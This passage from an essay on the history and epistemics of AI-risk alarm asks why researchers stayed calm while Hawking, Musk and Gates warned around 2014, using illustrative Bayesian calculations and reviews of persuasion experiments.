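The same blog post suggests that researchers may have been calm because their colleagues were. Each researcher sees that the others are not worried, assumes they have a good reason, and does not investigate. If 90 out of 100 calm researchers are copying the other ten, the field contains only ten independent opinions. The writer thought this might once have been the main explanation, but doubted it by 2017 because leading researchers had openly expressed uncertainty. Nobody seems to have measured how much copying there was.

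Bengio's essay is the fullest account any leading researcher has given of avoiding the subject. He wrote that his laboratory's systems were so incompetent compared with people that "it was difficult to feel a threat". Human-level AI seemed far off, so he assumed it would work differently from existing systems. He could not see how anyone would design safety mechanisms for a system nobody could describe. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, but he carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. When ChatGPT appeared, his first reaction was to look for its failures, and he found some.

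He explained this mainly by self-image. Researchers want to believe that they are doing good, he argued, so they dismiss painful thoughts about their work or find comfort in reassuring arguments. That same month, he told Time that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had thought would be great for humanity might be catastrophic.

Bengio was speaking in hindsight. In 2023 he thought he had been wrong, and people who change their minds tend to see their old opinion as a fault that needs a psychological explanation. LeCun might describe the same thoughts as good judgement. Bengio's interview with Knight in January 2016 supports his memory that AI systems were incompetent then, but only his memory supports the claim that he looked away from the risks. In the interview, he agreed that people should already be thinking about the eventual consequences, which does not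 sound like someone who could not face the subject.

His own story also supports the self-image explanation less than he suggests. In the winter of 2022–23 he presumably wanted to think well of his work as much as before, and he had known Russell's argument for several years. But the machines had changed, and he became alarmed over a few months as he saw how well ChatGPT and then GPT-4 used language and how much they seemed to reason. We would expect this if he had been calm mainly because the earlier systems were weak. Self-image may have made him slower to draw the conclusion, and it could explain why he spent the first weeks looking for mistakes, though a good scientist would do that too.

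Bengio also offered a less personal explanation, based on a disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and he believed the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard believed it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio credits Allan Dafoe with the general point that caution means different things in research and in decision-making. Scientists try not to claim what they can't demonstrate, while people responsible for safety try not to ignore dangers they can't rule out. An AI researcher who told a reporter in 2015 that there was no evidence of danger could have been following the rules of his profession, without being biased or ignorant.

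### Who is left to trust?

Each of these explanations is a reason to discount somebody's opinion. Alexander had warned that dismissing insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant would leave nobody to trust, but we don't need to dismiss either group completely.

Bias weakens testimony less than people often assume, and it weakens only the testimony that the bias would produce. Suppose an unbiased insider would sound calm 80% of the time if AI were safe and 40% of the time if it were dangerous. A calm interview is then twice as likely if AI is safe. If half of all insiders would sound calm whatever they believed, in order to protect the field, those figures rise to 90% and 70%, and a calm interview is still about 1.3 times as likely if AI is safe. An alarmed interview is three times as likely if AI is dangerous, with or without the bias.

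| What the insider says | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no bias | 80% | 40% | 2 for safety |
| Calm, half biased | 90% | 70% | 1.3 for safety |
| Alarmed, no bias | 20% | 60% | 3 for danger |
| Alarmed, half biased | 10% | 30% | 3 for danger |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Possible bias weakens an insider's calm statement as evidence, though the statement still counts for something. It does not weaken an alarmed statement from the same person, because nobody protecting the field would make one. For the same reason, people who work on AI risk are most persuasive when they concede something, as Grace did about how far off general AI is. Etzioni's concession about the long run deserves the same credit.

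Experts can be biased, but their knowledge also has limits. Ng knew what a translation program could do in 2015, but nobody had experience of controlling a machine more capable than people. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who comment on safety to experts on cement, who don't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. That is fair, but nobody had yet designed such a machine, and safety specialists had no accidents involving one to learn from either.

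None of these explanations can replace examining what the researchers argued. Yampolskiy attributes scepticism to ignorance, conflict of interest and wishful thinking, a diagnosis that makes sense only if the sceptics are wrong. He quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The line also applies to people paid to study the dangers of AI. LeCun worked for a company that profited from AI when he said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and Bostrom, who was building his reputation by warning about superintelligence, agreed with him.

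## What do the dismissals show about what set off the alarm?

A reader of the 2015 interviews could easily take the calm of Ng and LeCun as proof that deep learning did not set off the alarm. The reasoning has three steps:

1. If the results had caused the alarm through their technical content, the people who understood them best would have become alarmed first.
2. Those people stayed calm.
3. Something else therefore caused the alarm.

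The researchers quoted in newspapers did mostly stay calm, though the 2016 survey found more worry in the field as a whole. The argument's bigger weakness is its unstated premise that the same news affects everyone who understands it equally. If that premise is false, a result can alarm one competent reader without changing another's view.

### Why the same news moves people differently

Suppose an insider and an outsider both think there is a 10% chance of short timelines, meaning human-level AI within, say, 20 years. Both then read that a network has beaten the human error rate on ImageNet. How much each should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if timelines are short divided by its probability if they are long.

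| | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of short timelines, before | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the result if timelines are short | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the result if timelines are long | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of short timelines, after | 12.5% | 50% |

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The insider multiplies those odds by 90/70 and gets 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The outsider multiplies them by 90/10 and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed beforehand, but only the outsider's estimate has changed much.

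The insider and the outsider differ because the insider has watched error rates fall year after year, and thinks that more data and faster processors may be enough for image recognition, without any general intelligence. Suppose that if they are enough, the result is 90% likely whatever the timelines. If they aren't, suppose it is 90% likely with short timelines and 10% likely with long ones. An insider who sees a 75% chance that data and processors are enough will then put the result at 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% if timelines are long. An outsider who has never considered that possibility will put it at 10%.

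*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when this sort of disagreement can arise between people who reason perfectly. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, the evidence must push them in the same direction, however far apart they began. But if something else also affects the evidence, and they disagree about that, the same evidence can push them in opposite directions. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at a chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones has them and concludes that Jones is stronger.

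Specialists who understand the networks can still disagree with each other in this way. Tom Mitchell took the success of computer vision as a sign that few components were missing. Someone who still thought the brain was a million separate tricks would have counted vision as a few of them and concluded that almost all the others remained to be found.

Surprise is also a poor guide to how much a person should change a forecast. Google's captioning system must have surprised Poggio. But suppose he had put the chance of such a system appearing that year at 2% whether human-level AI was near or far off, because he thought captioning had little to do with human-level AI. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the system gave him no reason to change his forecast, however much it surprised him. He told Khatchadourian that if human intelligence was also just automatic association, he was wrong, and if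 not, he was right. "How do you decide?" he asked. He and the people who were impressed disagreed about what the result meant.

The unstated premise therefore fails in the case that matters, where one person knows much more than another about how a result came about. If data and processors solved image recognition, the outsider's 10% was too low and the move to 50% was a mistake. But a mistaken reading of a result can still cause alarm.

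### How far the insiders' calm should move us

The calm of prominent insiders may still be evidence about what caused the alarm. To see how strong that evidence is, we can treat three of the candidate causes set out at the start as competing explanations, equally likely at first: the technical content of the results (T), outsiders' reading of the results (O), and the arguments without the results (A).

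Prominent endorsement can wait, because somebody famous had to become worried before his worry could spread to anyone else.

Suppose that prominent insiders would sound calm with probability 0.2 if T is true, and 0.6 if O or A is true. Observing their calm then lowers the probability of T from 33% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 14%.

This calculation treats the interviews as a fair sample of insiders, which they were not. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the press would have found calm insiders to quote, whatever most insiders thought. The 0.2 then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and each 0.6 becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. T now falls only to 27%.

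| Explanation | Before | After, if the interviews are a fair sample | After, if the press might have found calm insiders anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical content (T) | 33% | 14% | 27% |
| Outsiders' reading (O) | 33% | 43% | 36% |
| Arguments without results (A) | 33% | 43% | 36% |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The result depends mostly on the 0.2, which is the unstated premise written as a number. Someone who thinks many specialists would stay calm about truly alarming results might raise the 0.2 to 0.4, and T would then fall only to 25%, even if the interviews were a fair sample.

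The observation doesn't distinguish O from A in either case. Insiders would have been about equally calm whether outsiders had misread the results or read a philosophy book. Proving that the alarm came from Bostrom's arguments, or that it came from newspaper hype, requires evidence other than the dismissals.

The insiders' comments might be a little better evidence of what set off the alarm than their calm alone. Many complained that progress was being overestimated, which suggests that they thought outsiders were misreading the results. If they had thought the alarm came from Bostrom, more of them might have attacked his reasoning. But they were answering reporters' questions about killer robots, and a researcher's guess at why Musk was worried is not good evidence of his actual reasons.

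The warnings and the dismissals also came from different people, so Ng's calm is direct evidence only about what failed to alarm Ng. Better evidence about what alarmed Hawking, Musk and Gates would be when they became worried, what they cited, and whether arguments like Bostrom's can persuade people on their own.

### When people became worried, and what they cited

The argument is much older than the alarm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly by 1960, according to Allan Dafoe and Russell, and Good described the intelligence explosion a few years later. Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s. From 2005 the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was publishing on the dangers of AI from Silicon Valley. But the audience for most of this work was transhumanists, people who hope to use technology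 to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Bostrom recalled "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all", as Khatchadourian reports. The argument had been available for decades without raising a general alarm, which suggests that it was not enough to raise one by itself.

A defender of the arguments can reply that nobody had put them together well until Bostrom's book came out in July 2014. Khatchadourian thought the book contributed more rigour than originality, since it organised ideas that had developed at the edges of academic thought. Dafoe and Russell attributed its impact to its clear explanation of why superintelligent AI could do enormous harm and why people should start work early. They quoted Bostrom's statement that "it is no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is close. But they were advocates replying to a critic two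 years later, so their account of why other people found the book convincing is only an informed opinion. Bostrom's disclaimer also doesn't rule out that recent advances in AI affected how readers responded. Someone who had just heard about a program that taught itself to play video games might have finished the book more worried than someone reading the same pages in 2005 would have been. Khatchadourian suggested that the book resonated because everyday technology had begun to look intelligent.

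Hawking's article in The Independent appeared two months before the book. According to a chronology on a University of Nottingham blog, the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence* inspired him and his co-authors to write the article. A film fits none of the three explanations, although it may only have given them an occasion to write. The article does mention results, but the one with the clearest date, a computer's win at Jeopardy!, was already three years old. If that win could set off alarm, it should have done so in 2011. The article is also hard to class as an outsider's misreading, because Russell, who co-wrote it, understood both the technical work and the argument.

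The evidence suggests that the arguments about AI risk alarmed Musk and Gates more than the latest systems did. Both men recommended Bostrom's book. Musk added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Gates, during a talk in China, asked of people who denied there was a problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Gates also put the danger some decades away, so he could worry without believing that the latest systems were nearly human. Musk's case is harder to judge because he had invested in DeepMind. If its work frightened him, T might be true of the man who did most to spread the alarm, even though it was false of Ng.

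The sources people cite for their alarm are imperfect evidence of what caused it. A book by an Oxford philosopher is easier to defend in public than an impression left by a demonstration, and someone already uneasy may look for a book that explains why.

The Asilomar panel of 2008–09 is the closest thing to a test of the arguments before deep learning. Some panellists seem to have worried that the meeting was based on "a perception of urgency", which Khatchadourian says came largely from the transhumanists. The arguments were therefore strong enough to get the field's main professional association to hold a meeting, but most attendees left unconvinced.

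### Alexander's experiment

In September 2016, Scott Alexander was writing an essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether someone had already written a better one. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he tested whether arguments change minds by asking readers to read an essay and answer some questions. He especially invited people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid.

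Alexander assigned each reader one of five essays, based on the last digit of the reader's birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous: a popular article from the website Wait But Why, Alexander's own draft, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written theirs. Hiding the names partly separates the arguments from the standing of the people who make them.

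Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' overall concern about AI risk, rated from 1 to 10, rose by an average of 0.5 points. Alexander had chosen this as his main measure in advance. The four essays on AI risk did not differ significantly from one another, but together they did significantly better than the placebo. About two thirds of the effect remained in a follow-up a month later. A commenter counted 3,627 people in the main experiment and 2,347 in the follow-up.

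He also asked about separate steps in the argument.

| Question, answered from 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| How likely is it to become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| How likely is it to become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| How likely is a superintelligence to turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| How likely is a hostile superintelligence to defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

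The essays moved opinions about when human-level AI would arrive by only 0.2 points, and opinions about hostility by twice as much. We would expect this if arguments mainly change people's estimates of the danger, while results change their estimates of the date. The differences are small, though, and points on such a scale are not probabilities.

Half a point on a ten-point scale is a modest effect, and the arguments may not have caused all of it. Another commenter worked out from Alexander's data that 50.4% of the placebo group, who read about simulations, had also become more concerned, compared with 62–64% of those who read about AI risk. The AI risk essays therefore raised the share who became more concerned by only about 13 percentage points. Readers could often guess what Alexander hoped to find, and one admitted feeling obliged to show at least some increase to avoid seeming closed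 to argument. Alexander had tried to limit this by giving only half the sample the questions beforehand, and the other half ended up with similar answers.

Another commenter doubted that logic had persuaded anyone. The essays stressed different points but had about the same effect, so the commenter suggested that any long text on AI risk might have made the subject feel more important. Alexander had noticed the similar effects too, and was a little surprised that essays with different emphases did not change readers' answers about different steps of the argument. He thought people might have raised all their answers because they had become more worried in general, but said the data were too noisy to tell.

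The sample is another limitation. The participants were volunteers who already read Alexander's blog, 60% of them said they knew the debate at least fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. The people most easily persuaded by the argument may have been persuaded years before. The roughly 1,000 participants with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, which Alexander did not think was clearly different from the average.

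However, the date of the experiment matters more than any of this for the question of what happened in 2014. By September 2016, anyone who read a blog about AI would have heard of AlphaGo's victory at Go and several years of other successes. The experiment shows that arguments can add some concern among people who know about the results, but it can't show how the same essays would have affected people who had never heard of the results, which is what A requires.

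A small average effect on readers is also compatible with a large effect on the world. To cause public alarm, Bostrom's book only had to change the views of a few very famous readers a lot, not those of every reader by half a point. Some of Alexander's participants did shift by three points or more.

### Newcomers and specialists

A Harvard event in March 2026 produced a larger shift, at least among newcomers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, then joined a longer conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

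| How much the person already knew about the argument | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

All these groups arrived with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates did not hold steady merely because the experts were already more worried. The question was about familiarity with arguments for AI risk, and a person could be an expert in those without having trained a network, so the experts in the bottom row may not resemble Ng and LeCun. They had probably already heard most of what Soares said. There were only ten of them, and two lowered their estimates. No comparison group heard a different talk, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

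People who know machine learning seem harder to persuade. The AI experts in Field's small reading experiment hardly changed their opinions, although they rated the extract from Russell as the most convincing. When asked what was wrong with their reading, one respondent wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to predictions that just extended a line on a graph. These complaints are about missing data, so a better-written philosophical argument would not have answered them.

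The pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* offers similar evidence. It showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. They preferred technical pieces, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. The sample is too small to give a good estimate of how large the preference was, and researchers can like an essay without being persuaded by it. But if researchers in 2014 had similar tastes, Bostrom's book was poorly suited to alarming them, and a calm reaction to it is weak evidence about the strength of its argument.

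### Triggers and enabling conditions

So far, a trigger has meant anything the alarm needed in order to rise when it did, which is a broad definition. Under it, dry grass and a dropped cigarette both count as triggers of a grass fire, but the grass may have been dry for weeks, so only the cigarette explains why the fire began on Tuesday afternoon.

It therefore helps to distinguish an enabling condition, which an alarm requires but which does not set it off, from a trigger in the stricter sense, which sets off the alarm and determines when it happens. One way to tell them apart is to imagine each occurring a year earlier or later. If Bostrom's book had come out in 2015, Musk could not have recommended it in 2014, and his warnings might well have come later or attracted less notice. If a deep network had won the ImageNet contest in 2011 instead of 2012, Hawking and Gates probably would not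 have spoken any sooner.

The results probably helped make the alarm possible, and the best evidence comes from periods when some of the conditions for it were missing.

| Period | Arguments | Deep-learning results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | In print, known mainly to enthusiasts | None yet that made much news | A panel of AI researchers met and was mostly sceptical |
| 2012–13 | In print, now including Bostrom's 2012 paper | ImageNet in 2012, Atari at the end of 2013 | No comparable wave of public warnings |
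| 2014 to January 2015 | Bostrom's book | More of the same, and on more tasks | Warnings by Hawking, Musk and Gates; the open letter |

In 2008–09 people were already making the arguments, but the new results had not yet appeared. The results had arrived by 2012–13, though few people had connected them with the arguments. There was no general alarm in either period. It came once both the arguments and the results were in place and famous people had begun to talk about them. Three periods are far too few to prove what caused the alarm, and the table allows other readings. News may take two years to travel from a conference to a newspaper, in which case the results could have been the trigger. The timing may also be partly chance, since Hollywood could have released *Transcendence* in any year.

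The claim is strongest for researchers. Shane Legg had predicted in 2011 that progress would bring the subject in from the fringe, and his prediction deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards. In January 2015 the conference in Puerto Rico brought together AI researchers and people who had worried about superintelligence for years. Max Tegmark, who hosted it, told Khatchadourian that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by the time of Bostrom's session people were ready to listen to each other. Many attendees then signed a letter that gave recent progress as a reason to begin work.

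Russell's example of unexpected progress was a YouTube video in which a designer tries to kick over a four-legged robot and it quickly regains its balance. "Locomotion: done," he said. A problem on which researchers had made slow progress for years suddenly looked solved. But Russell was citing a video of other people's work, much as any member of the public might. AI is a wide field, and specialists in one part of it see most of the others as outsiders. The distinction between T and O is therefore less clear in practice than it looked in the calculation. Researchers may have responded partly to the results they understood best and partly to an impression that many separate problems were being solved at once.

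Money is another possible explanation for their interest. Khatchadourian noted that researchers applied for Musk's $10 million in safety grants instead of mocking him. Grants can make a subject respectable, but they explain less well why people signed a letter that offered them nothing, or why the mood had changed by the time they reached Puerto Rico.

The researchers' reactions also suggest that the alarm depended on arguments. A network that labels photographs does not suggest human extinction to anyone who hasn't already heard some reason why intelligent machines might be dangerous. Progress made an old argument seem timely, but it would not have caused the alarm by itself. Because both were needed, we can't say what percentage of the alarm each caused, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

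### Public figures, researchers and the press

The disagreement about causes is easier to handle if we don't look for one cause that alarmed everybody. For the public figures, the arguments are the best-supported cause, particularly for Gates, though the results may have made those arguments more believable to them. Nothing they cited suggests that they had drawn a technical conclusion the specialists had missed, except possibly in Musk's case.

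For researchers who became more interested around 2014, progress in their own field probably mattered more. Good's work had been available since the 1960s, and they had mostly set it aside. But Legg, Omohundro and others were worried before deep learning came to dominate the field, so an argument, or progress of some other kind, could be enough to worry a specialist. Most of the researchers who became more willing to fund or sign something were interested rather than alarmed, and still thought other problems came first.

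The press responded to the fame of the people giving the warnings. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum article on mistakes about AI attributed the media's excitement to recent comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's new book, and did not cite a technical result as a cause. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) found that the public warnings between 2014 and 2018 came from prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was questionable, though their expertise in other fields was not in doubt. Galanos adds in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no experience of programming AI, and that they influenced policy discussions.

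Galanos describes who spread the message, and a person can pass on a sound argument without having written any code. Hawking's co-author Russell had plenty of experience in AI, but the headlines named Hawking. Prestige also mattered beyond those two men. Khatchadourian observed that by early 2015 the people speaking up had credentials that the early transhumanists lacked, and gave the example of the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who wrote about AI in the Evening Standard that January.

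Endorsement can therefore explain why newspapers in 2014 covered an argument they had mostly ignored in 2005, and why many of their readers first heard of it then, but not why the endorsers themselves were worried. The best clues to where they got the idea are still a Hollywood film, a philosopher's book and Musk's investment in DeepMind.
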